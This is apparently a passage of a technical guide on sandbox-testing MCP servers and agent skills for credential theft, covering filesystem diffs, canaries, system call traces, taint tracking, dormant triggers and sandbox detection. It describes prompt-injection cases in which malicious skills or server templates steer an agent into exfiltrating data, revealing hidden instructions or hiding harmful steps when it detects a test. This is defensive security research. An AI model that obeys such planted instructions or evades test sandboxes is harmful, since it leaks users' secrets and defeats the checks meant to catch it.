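
Resetting the project with Git is unsafe for the same reason. Dong and colleagues report that two frameworks for coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, use Git to reset the repository in their sandboxes. An ordinary Git reset restores the project's tracked files but not its hooks, so a script from one test could still be there during the next. A tester should restore the entire sandbox instead.

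#### New programs and staged data

A diff also lists any new program that a package installs. This would matter for many of the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* collected from public sources, because 607 of them included an instruction to install fake required software. Following that instruction would put a new program on the disk only if the download worked. In a sandbox with no network, the diff may show no new program, and the evidence is the failed download.

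Staged data can be harder to recognise than the base64 file in the example. Huang and colleagues studied several flaws in Anthropic's Git server, including one in `git_add`, a tool that prepares files for a commit but did not check whether they were inside the repository. Given the path of a private key elsewhere on the disk, it copied the key's contents into Git's internal storage. The caller received the key only after a second tool, `git_diff_staged`, displayed the prepared changes.

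A snapshot between the two calls would have listed a new file under `.git/objects`. Git compresses the files there, so a plain text search for the canary would not have found it. The tester has to decompress such files before searching them, as with archives and many PDFs.

A related flaw in the server's `git_init` tool let a caller turn any writable folder into a repository, including `.ssh`, where users keep their SSH keys. Other Git tools could then return those keys. Here the diff would have shown a new `.git` folder inside `.ssh`, an obvious warning, before any key appeared in a response.

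#### How much runtime evidence helps

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) used filesystem changes as one of four kinds of runtime evidence about agent skills, along with system calls and processes, network activity, and the actions that the agent took or refused. In a test on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, a language model that judged each skill from its contents alone had an F1 score of 0.70. This score combines the share of malicious skills found with the share of warnings that were correct. Adding the runtime evidence raised it to 0.85 and reduced false alarms from 21 to five.

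The team did not test the four kinds of evidence separately, so the filesystem changes may have contributed little to the improvement. The sandboxed agent also had instructions to skip harmful actions, such as installing persistence, and to record what it skipped. Skipped actions don't change any files, so they don't appear in the diff. Someone using a similar setup has to read the agent's record alongside the diff, or run the skill with an agent that does not have these instructions.

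### What leaves the diff empty

A package that reads a key, tries to upload it and exits leaves an empty diff, whether or not the upload succeeds. An empty diff is evidence that the call made no lasting change in the folders the snapshots covered, but it is not evidence that the package left the planted secrets alone.

#### Reads and data in memory

A system call trace shows which files a program opened. Linux also records when a program last read a file, but it does not update this access time on every read, and the file's owner can reset it. A changed access time on a planted key is a reason to investigate, but an unchanged one is only weak evidence that the key was not read.

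To find a secret that a program holds only in memory, the tester can pause the sandbox and save its memory before the program exits. Firecracker can do this for a whole virtual machine, and a Linux tool called CRIU can do it for individual processes.

The tester should search the saved memory for the planted secret rather than compare the memory with an earlier copy, because a list of memory changes would be far too long to read. In the sessions that Dong and colleagues measured, each step changed 12.2% of the process memory on average, compared with about 0.005% of the filesystem. The search has to happen before the program exits, and it can still miss a secret that the program has encrypted.

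#### Temporary files

If a program creates a file and deletes it before the second snapshot, the diff won't show it. A live monitor can record the file's name and the time, but the contents may be gone by then. A tracer that pauses the program before each file deletion can save a copy first.

A program can also delete a file while keeping it open. Linux removes the name immediately but keeps the data until the program closes the file. While the sandbox is paused, the tester can find such files in each process's list of open files under `/proc` and copy them from there.

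#### Separate mounts and changes outside the sandbox

A snapshot of one disk does not include other storage attached to the same folder tree. Before the test, the tester should list every mount in the container and include all the writable ones in the comparison, whether they are on disk or in memory.

If a sandbox shares a folder with the host and a file in that folder is hard-linked to a location elsewhere on the host, a program in the sandbox can change the file at both locations. Docker's filesystem rules do not prevent this because they check only the path the program used. A snapshot of the shared folder would show the change but not the other location it affected. The hardened configuration avoids the problem because it shares no host folders.

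Some changes happen outside the sandbox. Docker says its sandboxes for AI agents, like Claude Code's sandbox, do not contain local MCP servers, which run on the host. A snapshot of the agent's virtual machine would not include anything these servers wrote. Docker's sandboxes may also share a folder of agent skills, so a change made there from one sandbox can affect another.

A filesystem diff also misses changes to the clipboard. Docker warns that programs in its local sandboxes can write text to the host's clipboard, and the malware from the fake exchange servers replaced cryptocurrency addresses that users had copied. A tester can put a known address on a clipboard inside the sandbox and check whether it is still there after the call.

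Comparing files can miss attacks that consist only of instructions, because a malicious skill can persuade an agent to give biased advice or reveal its hidden instructions without changing anything on the disk. *MalSkillBench* found no useful system call evidence for these attacks and used a language model to judge the agent's output instead.

#### Taking a snapshot after every call

A diff between snapshots taken at the start and end of a session won't show a file that the first call creates and the third call deletes. Taking a snapshot after every call reveals it.

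A sandbox can give each call its own overlay layer, which then contains only the files that call changed. Ordinary OverlayFS does not allow this on a running server. Dong and colleagues explain that OverlayFS fixes its list of layers when the filesystem is mounted. Changing the list requires unmounting the filesystem, which is impossible while a program has files open. Their system, DeltaBox, uses a modified version that freezes the current layer and adds a new one without stopping the program. DeltaBox saves the files and the process memory in 10.83 milliseconds.

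*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that can take snapshots between tool calls. The system saves changes to files and process memory, and it added 1% to 3% to the time agents took to complete system and database administration tasks.

Both teams built their systems so that agents could undo mistakes and try other approaches, and neither tested them on malware. They measured the low overheads with language-model agents, which spend much of their time waiting for the model, and this waiting can hide the delay. An automatic driver with no model would have less waiting time, but 11 milliseconds is very little in a scan that takes several seconds.

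A tester can get most of the benefit without either system by hashing a small home folder after every call. This gives the same list of file changes, although it does not save the memory. The diff will still miss a file that appears and disappears within a single call, so the live monitor has to keep running.

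## Following planted secrets from file to exit

If a package reads a private key, keeps it in memory and tries to send it, a filesystem diff won't show the theft. To show that such a package is stealing data, a tester needs evidence that it read the secret and that the same data then reached an exit or was on its way to one.

Opening a secret file or attempting a network connection is weak evidence of theft on its own. A file-search tool may open `.env` and also check for updates, so a log of its opened files and attempted connections can look much like a credential stealer's. The two programs differ in whether they put the contents of `.env` into the connection.

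Testers can look for leaks of a planted secret, or canary, by searching everything that comes out of the sandbox for it, or by using a system call trace to match a read of the secret's file with a later connection attempt. They can also use taint tracking, which labels the secret and follows the label as the data moves. Each of these three methods can find leaks that the previous one misses, but it also takes more work and can raise more false alarms.

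### The response as a way out

The tool's response leaves the container even when the network is off. The host then adds it to the language model's context, the text that the model works from. The model can then include the data in an argument to any other tool the agent has.

In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) showed that a malicious server can use the agent to steal data from another server. They took the example weather server from Anthropic's documentation and, in fewer than 25 lines of code, added a tool that posts data to a web address and a prompt template that offers personalised weather advice. They installed it in Claude Desktop alongside a legitimate server for Monzo, a British bank. When the test user asked for a forecast through the template, the agent followed the template's instructions and fetched the account balance from the banking server. It then passed the balance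 to the weather server, which posted it to the researchers' web address.

The two servers never communicated directly. The banking server returned the balance in an ordinary, correct response, and the agent passed it to the weather server. Claude Desktop asked for approval before each call, including the last, so the attack also depended on the user not questioning why a weather tool would send "research data".

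In a sandbox with no network, the final upload would have failed because the weather server made that web request itself. But if the tester had replaced the bank with a local stand-in, the balance would already have reached the weather server. A tester who examined the weather server alone would have seen no theft, because there would have been no balance to steal. It therefore makes sense to install a harmless server with canaries in its responses alongside the package, let a real agent follow the package's prompts, and search for the canaries in the arguments the package receives.

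Most leaks into the model's context are accidents. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills and confirmed that 520 exposed credentials. In 394, the credentials appeared in printed output, which agent software passes to the model. Only 68 sent credentials to an attacker's server. The printed leaks usually came from a debugging line that the developer had forgotten to remove. One skill for Google Workspace printed its login tokens, and anyone who could influence the agent could then ask it to repeat them. A tester should therefore search printed output and error messages as well as the formal result of each call.

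### Finding a canary in an output

#### Making and placing canaries

A canary is most useful when the tester can tell where it came from. Chen and colleagues gave every skill its own marker and planted fake keys in environment variables, in configuration files such as `.env`, and in the arguments that the skill's documentation asked for. A tester can also use a different value in each place, so that a canary in the output shows where it was planted as well as which package was being tested.

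Source code also needs canaries, because a search for fake passwords would find leaked code only if the code contained one of them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm Mitiga in which a skill copied out an entire codebase in four user interactions and left the audit log empty.

The values should look real, because malware may check a key's format before sending it. In *PHANTOM* (2026), three models of automated scanners flagged 39.1% of canaries made from fixed templates as suspicious, but only 13% of those tailored to a particular organisation. A test sandbox is easier to make convincing than a company network, since it only has to resemble one plausible developer's computer.

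*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for computers that hold both real credentials and canaries. Suppose there are m real credentials and k canaries, and a thief who can't tell them apart takes one at random. If β is the detector's miss rate, then:

```
P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)
```

With three real credentials, nine canaries and a miss rate of 0.1, the chance of detection is 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%. A test sandbox should contain no real credentials, so the 0.75 becomes 1 however many canaries are planted. Planting more still helps, but only because different malware searches different places.

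Some canaries, such as fake credentials, can also alert their owner when somebody tries to use them, even if nobody noticed the leak. This can't happen while the data is confined to the sandbox, but it is useful if the tester has opened the network or a hosted language model reads the sandbox's files.

#### Searching what the model reads

Tan and colleagues' SandScope plants separate canaries in environment variables, files and tool arguments. It then searches for them in the parts of each reply the model is likely to read: fields named `prompt` or `messages`, and the text values in structured results. It skips very short values and metadata such as identifiers.

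The scanner searches for the whole canary and for pieces of its beginning, middle and end, because programs often print only part of a key. It repeats the search after removing separators and after decoding base64, hexadecimal and ROT13, a simple letter substitution. In a test with seven ways of disclosing a secret, plain text matching found three and the extended search found all seven.

In a controlled trial with 30 small programs, SandScope correctly flagged 16 and cleared 12, with no false alarms. The two it missed imitated malware that reports to a remote server, and their output contained no sign of this for the scanner to find.

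Tan and colleagues also re-ran 33 real MCP repositories with a wider choice of tool calls and found 60 matches in 12 of them. These totals include matches that may not be leaks. In one repository, a tool for inspecting the environment returned the canary planted there. The same call would reveal a real key, although showing the environment is the tool's purpose. In another, the canary was part of the tool's own argument, and the server only repeated it in an error message.

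A search with no matches doesn't prove that the canary stayed in the sandbox. If a program encrypts, compresses or hashes the canary, or a language model summarises it, the result may contain no recognisable piece of it. The tester can decompress common formats and add the canary's standard hashes to the search list, but can't search for a canary encrypted with an unknown key.

#### Three runs that isolate a flaw

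A canary in a tool's response shows that the planted secret got out, but not whether the tool was allowed to return it. For example, a file reader is supposed to return the contents of a file in its own folder when given the path. Huang and colleagues' MCP-FSD plants a fake credential outside a tool's permitted area and runs three tests to find out whether the tool goes beyond that area.

| Run | Required result | What it rules out |
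|---|---|---|
| Hostile input, no sandbox | The response contains the fake credential | The suspicious code can't actually be exploited |
| Harmless input, sandbox on | The tool works and the sandbox blocks nothing | The sandbox is so strict that it breaks the tool |
| Hostile input, sandbox on | The response does not contain the credential | The tool read the credential from a permitted location |

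The third run would be weak evidence without the second, because a server that crashed in the sandbox would not return the credential either. An explicit permission error in the third run is better evidence than an empty response, which doesn't show what the operating system blocked.

The first run has no sandbox because Huang and colleagues were looking for flaws in servers they assumed were not malicious. Someone testing a possibly malicious package should do all three runs inside a disposable virtual machine and switch only the inner file restrictions on and off.

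All 150 of the team's confirmed instances passed this three-part test. One was the `git_add` flaw described earlier, in which Anthropic's Git server passed unchecked file paths to the GitPython library. In the first run, `git_add` followed by `git_diff_staged` returned the fake credential from elsewhere on the disk. In the second, the same two calls worked normally on a file inside the repository. In the third, the operating system refused access to the credential, and the response did not contain it.

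Version 2026.1.14 fixed the flaw by using Git's own command-line program, which rejects files outside the repository. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026) rates the flaw 6.4 out of 10 for severity. The maintainers fixed the related `git_init` flaw by removing the tool. Confining the other Git tools to their repository would not have protected an `.ssh` folder that `git_init` had turned into a repository.

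MCP-FSD's main limitation is that it looks for evidence only in tools' responses. A tool passes the test if it reads a secret but reports only the number of lines, or if it sends the secret somewhere else. The team also had to specify the sequence of `git_add` and `git_diff_staged`, since the system does not search for such sequences itself.

### Joining a read to a connection attempt

With the network off, the tester has no upload to search, but a system call trace can record both the read and the failed connection. On Linux, testers often use a program called strace, which can also follow any new processes that the package starts. Here is a simplified, invented example of its output:

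```
412  14:02:07.118  openat("/home/tester/.ssh/id_ed25519") = 5
412  14:02:07.118  read(5, ..., 4096) = 411
412  14:02:07.121  socket(AF_INET, SOCK_STREAM) = 6
412  14:02:07.121  connect(6, 203.0.113.7:443) = ENETUNREACH
```

Process 412 opens a planted SSH key as file descriptor 5 and reads 411 bytes from it. Within three milliseconds of the read, it creates a socket, descriptor 6, and tries to connect to port 443 of an outside address. The kernel returns a "network is unreachable" error.

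If a currency converter produced these four lines, they would be strong evidence of theft, but a deployment tool that logs in to servers with SSH keys could produce a similar trace in normal use.

A real trace can contain thousands of calls, so the tester needs to reduce it. *QUT-DV25* (2025), a dataset of traces from Python package installations, groups calls by purpose, such as file access, networking and starting processes. A theft test can start with a short list of every access to a canary file, every network call and every new process.

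The trace can also show which part of a package was responsible. *GoLeash* (2025) describes a monitor for Go programs that records the call stack, the chain of functions that led to each system call. In a package with dozens of dependencies, this can help identify the one that opened the key. Identifying it is harder with JavaScript and Python servers, where the stack mostly contains the interpreter's own functions.

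Traces can reveal network use that a tool's description leaves out. In Tan and colleagues' 33 re-runs, four servers showed signs of outside communication that the scanner had not predicted from their descriptions. One was a desktop configuration tool that tried to connect to a host that supports a web browser, but was blocked. A tester could ask the developer about these attempts, but they are not evidence of theft, because no canary linked them to a file read.

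#### What the trace leaves out

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that reading environment variables leaves no record of file access. A program receives them in memory when it starts and can read them later without a system call. The trace therefore shows the connection attempt but not the read, and the tester has to find the canary in an output or follow it inside the program.

A program can also map a file into memory and then read it without making read calls, although the trace still shows it opening and mapping the file. An ordinary trace can miss requests made through io_uring altogether. Docker's default seccomp profile blocks io_uring, so testers who keep that profile avoid this gap.

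#### When several processes share the work

The read and the connection may happen in different processes. One script might copy a key to a temporary file and exit, and another program might send that file a minute later. The trace contains all these events, but no single process both read the original key file and opened the connection.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, use eBPF to follow such chains. Their system starts with a label on the agent's process and spreads it by four rules:

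- A new process inherits its parent's label.
- A labelled process labels every file it writes.
- A labelled file labels every process that reads it.
- When a labelled process exits, its parent receives the label.

To find theft, a tester would start with the label on a canary file instead of the agent.

In the team's test, a script wrote a temporary file, another command renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed this chain in all 30 runs of each version on each of two types of computer. It slowed the test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. A comparison program that recorded only the agent's own activity lost the chain at the last step. Every run used the same prepared scenario, so the result shows that the method is repeatable but doesn't measure what share of real attacks it would follow. The prototype doesn't track pipes or network connections, so a tester would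 have to add a rule to detect a secret leaving the sandbox.

### Taint tracking

Agent-Warden's rules are a coarse form of taint tracking. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley) describes the general technique, in which a tracker labels data from a chosen source, such as a canary file, and checks for that label at chosen sinks, such as network connections. A taint policy specifies where labels start, how they spread, and what happens when labelled data reaches a sink.

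The usual rule for spreading is that a result gets a label if any of its inputs had one:

```
label(a + b) = label(a) OR label(b)
```

Schwartz and colleagues describe a program that doubles its input and then adds 5. If the input is 20, the program calculates 40 and then 45. A text search for 20 would find neither result, but both have the label. A label can likewise follow a key through encryption that makes the text unrecognisable.

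The tracker can make two kinds of error. Overtainting labels data that did not come from the source, which can cause a false alarm. Undertainting loses the label, so the tracker can miss a leak. This can happen when a secret affects which part of a program runs but isn't used to calculate the output. For example, a program might print "yes" if a password starts with a certain letter, which reveals something about the password, but simple rules don't label the "yes".

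*Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) puts the overhead of following every value inside a program at between 2 and 10 times. Many systems therefore track only processes and files, and don't record what happens inside each process.

#### How SkillDetonate works

Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate to track secrets through agent skills. It runs each skill with a real agent in a Docker container, where a virtual filesystem controls what each read returns. The skill's own files open normally. Files on a list of sensitive paths, including SSH keys and `.env` files, return only a numbered marker, such as `#data7`. Other files outside the skill appear not to exist.

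A kernel monitor can't track how the language model uses the text in its context, but the marker makes it possible to follow data through the model. The model receives the marker instead of the secret, so if `#data7` appears in a command the model writes, that part of the command came from the sensitive file.

Outside the model, SkillDetonate uses eBPF to record reads, writes and program launches, and builds a graph of processes and files. If a process reads a labelled file, every file it writes afterwards gets the label. The label doesn't depend on the contents, so it survives encryption and compression that would defeat a text search. SkillDetonate also follows values inside a single process, in case one program reads, encodes and sends the secret.

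The system raises an alarm when a skill breaks either of two rules:

- **Confidentiality:** data from a sensitive file must not reach an outside address that is not on the allowlist.
- **Integrity:** the skill may write only to permitted folders, and must not install or run programs from untrusted sources.

The integrity rule covers attacks that steal nothing, such as installing a back door.

SkillDetonate ran with a working internet connection, but the sandbox's sensitive files contained only markers, so no real secrets could leave it. A tester who wants to keep malware off the internet could instead raise an alarm when a labelled process attempts a connection. One drawback of the markers is that `#data7` does not look like a private key, so a program that checks the format may stop before it tries to send anything.

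#### Results and misses

Ji and colleagues tested each skill in its original form and in two disguised forms. In the first, they rewrote the suspicious parts so that scanners would not detect them. In the second, they packed the harmful part away so that it appeared only when the skill ran.

| | Original | Rewritten | Packed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious benchmark skills detected | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
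| Real malicious skills detected | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| Harmless skills flagged | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Harmless skills flagged without taint tracking | 20.0% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 16.0% |

The last two rows show the value of linking a read to an exit. Without taint tracking, SkillDetonate still detected 95.8% of the malicious benchmark skills, but it could no longer distinguish theft from a harmless skill opening a sensitive file or using the network. The false-positive rates come from only 150 harmless cases across the three forms, so 2% is three false alarms and 16% is 24.

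SkillDetonate relied on a different feature to detect packed skills. When a skill creates a new instruction file while running, SkillDetonate gives that file to the agent to follow. Without this feature, it detected 30% of packed skills instead of 95.3%. It also detected 89.3% of skills in a fourth form, made with a separate disguising tool that SkillDetonate was not designed against. Including this form lowers the benchmark average to 94.8%.

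Ji and colleagues took the real skills from *MalSkillBench*'s collection of 703, keeping the 622 whose harmful behaviour they could reproduce in a Linux sandbox. Cisco's static scanner detected 98.6% of these in their original form, compared with 87.6% for SkillDetonate. The static scanner's detection rate fell to about 10% on the disguised forms.

The team sorted every missed real skill by cause. Most often, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out. Other skills needed something the sandbox lacked, such as a live server, an access key or an account. The few remaining skills exceeded the 15-minute time limit. In these cases the harmful behaviour did not happen during the test, so more accurate taint tracking would not have caught it.

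### Does one secret taint everything?

Labels can spread much further than the data they mark. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) describes the basic problem. When a program reads one file and writes another, a tracker that can't see inside the program assumes, often wrongly, that information passed between them.

MCP servers are especially prone to this because one process may handle every call for hours. Suppose a server reads its own access key from `.env` when it starts. Under SkillDetonate's graph rule, every file the server writes afterwards gets the label, including routine logs. If the tracker treats network requests the same way, every request gets it too. *HADES* (2024), which covers attacks on company networks, describes the same problem in other long-running processes, where the tracker treats each input as a cause of every later output.

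Tracking a whole agent session makes the problem worse. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), if all of a session's memory shares one label, the tracker misses nothing, but a single untrusted web excerpt makes most of the memory unusable. Labelling each item separately is more practical, although an attacker may be able to obscure an item's source. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulations of agent systems with different sizes and arrangements of tools, better designs slowed the spread of labels but could not fully prevent the loss of usefulness. Such systems therefore also need rules for removing labels.

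A tracker that spreads labels widely can also miss leaks. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares two trackers on 400 scenarios. FIDES, which treats a path from source to sink as strong evidence that data moved along it, raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 real flows. NeuroTaint, which also checks whether the content at the sink resembles the source, raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 real flows.

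SkillDetonate's 2% false-positive rate suggests that over-labelling is manageable in a short test. Labels start at only a few sensitive files, and the confidentiality rule raises an alarm only when data reaches an address outside the allowlist. But the benchmark may not include enough harmless skills that need a credential to work.

Many skills need to send credentials to work. Chen and colleagues ran 3,156 skills with fake credentials while recording system calls and network traffic, and 1,427 showed at least one suspicious sign. Reviewers compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation and judged 907 of the 1,427 harmless, because those skills needed to send the credential and openly said they would. A service that tests such skills needs a suitable allowlist for each one, or it will probably flag far more than 2% of harmless packages.

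Testers can limit over-labelling by restarting the server before each call to clear the labels, except in tests of linked calls. They can also give each canary its own label, because a weather server's access key should reach the weather service but an SSH key should not. *Marlin* (2024) removes labels after a set time or number of steps, which makes sense for a system that monitors a network continuously. In a package test, this would mainly help malware that waits before sending.

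A tester who is still unsure about an alarm can repeat the run with a canary file of a different size. If a simulated service receives a larger upload whenever the file is larger, the upload very likely contains the file, even if the upload is encrypted. Request sizes can vary for other reasons, so the tester should do several runs with each file.

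## What a test run misses

Checking whether a secret leaves the sandbox detects theft only if the package tries to steal something during the test. A malicious package may not try because it is waiting for a condition that the sandbox doesn't meet, has recognised the sandbox, or has failed to download its harmful part. Other packages do harm openly, by using a service they have permission to use or by giving advice that an agent acts on later. Some servers run on somebody else's computer, so their code never enters the sandbox.

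### Dormant triggers

A dormant trigger is a condition, such as a date or an account, that must hold before malicious code acts. In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues searched two community registries for malicious agent skills, narrowing the collection in stages, and found many dormant triggers (*Do Not Mention This to the User*, 2026).

| What the team did | Skills left |
|---|---|
| Collected skills from both registries | 98,380 |
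| Picked out those with suspicious code or instructions | 4,287 |
| Ran these and kept those with at least one sign of harm | 762 |
| Reviewed these by hand and confirmed them as malicious | 157 |

Each of the 4,287 candidate skills ran in a Docker container for up to 60 seconds. The container held honeypot credentials (fake API and SSH keys), and the team recorded system calls, file changes and network traffic without forwarding outgoing traffic to the internet. Each skill ran three to five times with different inputs, some written by a language model from the skill's description. The signs of harm were trying to send out a fake key, connecting to an undocumented domain, decoding hidden code, and using administrator rights unexpectedly.

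Two reviewers then examined the logs and code of all 762 skills. Most of the 605 they did not confirm were tools with a legitimate reason for this behaviour, such as credential managers and penetration-testing utilities.

The reviewers read a random tenth (413 skills) of the 4,130 candidates that remained unconfirmed. In 93.2% of these, they found triggers that had not fired during the run. The code would run only at a certain time, in a certain environment such as a production server, or after something had built up over several sessions. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools. The remaining 1.9% were attacks that store a payload in one session and run it in a later one.

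If the same share holds for all 4,130 skills, about 3,850 had dormant triggers, nearly 25 times the number confirmed. But nobody saw these triggers fire. The classification depends on reading code, and legitimate programs also contain branches that run only on certain machines.

The figure also fits badly with another of the team's results. The 605 skills the reviewers had already examined are part of the 4,130, so a random sample of 413 should contain about 60 of them. Most of the 605 were harmless, so the sample should include more than 30 harmless skills from this group alone, but the reviewers counted only about 20 in the whole sample. The study is good evidence that a one-minute run leaves most suspicious code unexercised, but much weaker evidence of how much malware there is. The search covered only skills that a static scan had flagged, and the team ran just a small sample of the other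 94,093, to build a set of harmless examples.

One of the confirmed skills, *Stealth Ops*, downloaded its payload only outside working hours, and only if it had root access and the computer's name suggested a production system. Two others did nothing until they received a codeword through Claude Code's hooks. An ordinary test during working hours would meet none of these conditions.

Running each package for longer is the simplest countermeasure, but the container time adds up quickly. Testing 4,287 candidates for one minute each takes about three days of container time. Testing them for a day each takes almost 12 years, or 67 days with 64 containers running at once, and would still miss a trigger set for next month. Long runs make sense for the few packages that already look suspicious.

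Changing the date takes much less effort. A container uses the host's calendar clock, but a microVM has its own, so the tester can rerun the package in a microVM with the clock set a week, a month and a year ahead. Some tools also speed up a program's clock, so that an hour's wait passes in seconds. A false date causes errors of its own, for example when certificates appear to have expired, and the tester has to separate these from the package's normal behaviour. The tester also has to guess which dates matter, and changing the clock won't set off triggers that depend on an account or a place.

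Testing for attacks that span sessions requires a sandbox that keeps its state. The tester runs the agent, closes it, and restarts it with the same home folder, settings and stored memory. This has to be a separate run from tests that reset the sandbox after every call. A snapshot between sessions is especially useful because a payload that remains on the machine between them has to be in some file.

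Forced execution makes a program run branches that it would otherwise enter only with different inputs or in a different environment. Ji and colleagues recommend it for skills too, with the agent carrying out conditional instructions whether or not their conditions hold. This can reveal what a dormant branch does without waiting for its conditions to be met. But a forced branch may crash because it lacks the data it needs, or it may be one that could never run in practice. If the author encrypted the hidden code with a key that the sandbox doesn't have, forcing the branch won't reveal what that code does.

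When a static scan has found the condition that triggers a branch, meeting that condition is usually better than forcing the branch. For example, if the code checks for a certain computer name, the tester can give the sandbox that name, and the program then runs as its author intended. Branches that depend on a condition nobody has noticed remain untested.

### Recognising the sandbox

Some malware does nothing harmful when it detects signs of a test. In July 2026, Sui and colleagues found that seven malware-analysis sandboxes differed measurably from real computers set up for AI work, and that building a convincing imitation of such a computer takes far more effort than detecting a shallow one. Sandbox makers responded to earlier detection methods by first hiding the signs of virtual machines, then moving some tests to physical computers, and later giving fresh systems a false history of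 use.

People who test AI tool packages can make a sandbox resemble a real user's machine more easily than other malware analysts can, because testing a skill requires a working agent anyway. They can install the same agent application that users have, add a few ordinary MCP servers, and include a project with some months of Git history. Someone has to keep this environment up to date, and it will still resemble only one kind of user.

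Running the package in two different environments helps more than perfecting one. If it reads an SSH key in only one of them, given the same inputs, that difference is a reason to investigate. Agents behave a little differently each time, so a skill needs several runs in each environment before a difference means much.

When a skill is tested, the agent can also reveal that it is in a test. Ji and colleagues point out that a skill can instruct the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox, or persuade it to stop, postpone or tone down the harmful step. The tester should therefore keep any mention of testing out of the agent's own instructions and vary the requests between runs. The tester can also look for sandbox checks in the skill's text. A skill for formatting spreadsheets has no obvious reason to include one, so its presence is suspicious even if the run shows no other sign of harm.

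Testers deliberately remove the sandbox's network connection to stop ordinary uploads, but this is also the hardest difference to hide, because most computers that will run the package have a connection. The package needs no special code for detecting sandboxes, since its first failed connection reveals the difference. Its author also loses very little by making it wait for a connection, because stolen data is useless to the author until it leaves the machine.

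A test run can't be both completely safe and completely realistic. Simulated network services are a compromise, provided that name lookups also stay inside the sandbox, but they imitate only what the tester has thought of. A program can learn that it is offline without trying to connect, for example by listing the network devices, so a system call trace with no connection attempts is a poor reason to skip the simulated run. A testing service that has the resources should run every package both offline and with simulated services.

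### Second-stage payloads

Many malicious skills rely on second-stage payloads, which arrive only after installation. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 118 of the 157 confirmed skills contained commands to fetch and run outside code. One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, and at least 83 of those contained such commands. At most 35 of the other 72 skills did, or about half, which is still high.

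If a package has to download its harmful code, that code never arrives in a sandbox without a network. The diff may be empty, no canary appears in any output, and the run looks much like one from a harmless package that couldn't check for updates. The fake exchange servers of November 2026 would have stopped at the failed download.

The trace usually records the failed connection, and the tester should mark the test as incomplete if the package stopped running afterwards. Reading the code around the failed download is often enough to judge the package. Liu and colleagues did not forward traffic to the internet either, but their reviewers had the code as well as the logs. A skill that pipes an unknown script straight into a command shell is suspicious whatever the script contains.

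If the code is unclear, the tester can separately fetch the second-stage file that the package tries to download. A downloader on a disposable machine saves the file without running it and records its hash. A simulated server then delivers the file to the package inside the sandbox, so the second stage can run with no route to the internet. The tester may still not have the right file, because the attacker's server may have shut down or may send something harmless to an unfamiliar visitor. The request can also alert the attacker.

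The code a package downloads may also change after the test. Shen and colleagues describe an MCP server that loads its main code from a content delivery network, a service that distributes copies of files from many locations. An attacker who takes over that source can change the server's behaviour without changing the installed package, and MCP gives clients no built-in way to detect this. A tester can avoid the problem by rejecting any package that runs downloaded code without checking it against a fixed hash. This rule would also reject some legitimate packages, such as those that fetch a web browser or a compiled component during installation.

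### Misuse of a permitted service

A package can steal data without contacting any suspicious address. A clear example is postmark-mcp, a server that lets an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email delivery service. In September 2025, somebody copied Postmark's own version from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, where Postmark had not published its server. Postmark had nothing to do with the copy.

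Koi, the security firm that reported the theft, traced it to one line added in version 1.0.16. The line put an outside address in the Bcc field, which sends a hidden copy of an email to an extra recipient. According to The Hacker News, the package was first uploaded on 15 September and version 1.0.16 followed on 17 September. That left little time for the earlier versions to build trust, which is how Postmark describes their purpose. The package had 1,643 downloads in total.

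Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* includes the full code of version 1.0.18 and identifies the hidden recipient as the only notable difference from version 1.0.15. From the code, readers can work out what each kind of test would have shown.

#### With no network

The server exits at startup if an access key, a sender's address or one other setting is missing. A tester can supply fake values, but the server then calls Postmark to check that the key works. In a container with no network, this call fails, and the server prints an error and exits before opening an MCP connection.

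The driver therefore never receives a list of tools and never sends an email. The server's code writes no files, so the diff is empty apart from background noise. The trace contains a failed attempt to reach Postmark, the service the package is supposed to use. Version 1.0.15 would have produced the same evidence.

#### With a permitted connection

Allowing connections to Postmark would have let the server start, but an ordinary connection log would not have exposed the theft. The server sends each email to Postmark with the extra recipient included, and Postmark delivers the hidden copy. The log would show traffic only to a permitted host, even though the attacker would receive the test email.

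#### With a simulated mail service

A better test uses a small stand-in for Postmark that accepts the fake key, records every request and delivers nothing. The tester runs both versions against it and makes the same call to the `sendEmail` tool. From the code, the recorded requests would differ like this:

| Field in the request | Version 1.0.15 | Version 1.0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| From | `tester@example.com` | `tester@example.com` |
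| To | `alice@example.com` | `alice@example.com` |
| Bcc | Absent | An address at an unrelated domain |
| Subject | `canary-subject-51c2` | `canary-subject-51c2` |

The tester has to look at the request to find the hidden copy, because the reply to the agent doesn't mention it. The reply contains a success message, a message ID, the intended recipient and the subject.

The result of a test run also depends on which tools the tester calls. Koi wrote that the server copied every email, but in the code Snyk published, only `sendEmail` adds the extra recipient. A second sending tool, which uses templates, does not, and neither do the tools that list templates and fetch delivery statistics. A tester who never called `sendEmail` would have seen nothing wrong.

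#### What the comparison can't do

A tester who compares versions doesn't need to know what to look for. Koi's system flagged postmark-mcp because the package's behaviour had changed. Waiting for a public warning would have taken longer, since OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public vulnerability database, is dated 26 September, nine days after the malicious release.

Comparing versions fails if the first one was already malicious. The tester can instead check that every address in an outgoing email comes from the call's arguments or the user's settings. Similar rules work for other services. For example, a tool for saving files should upload them only to the user's own account.

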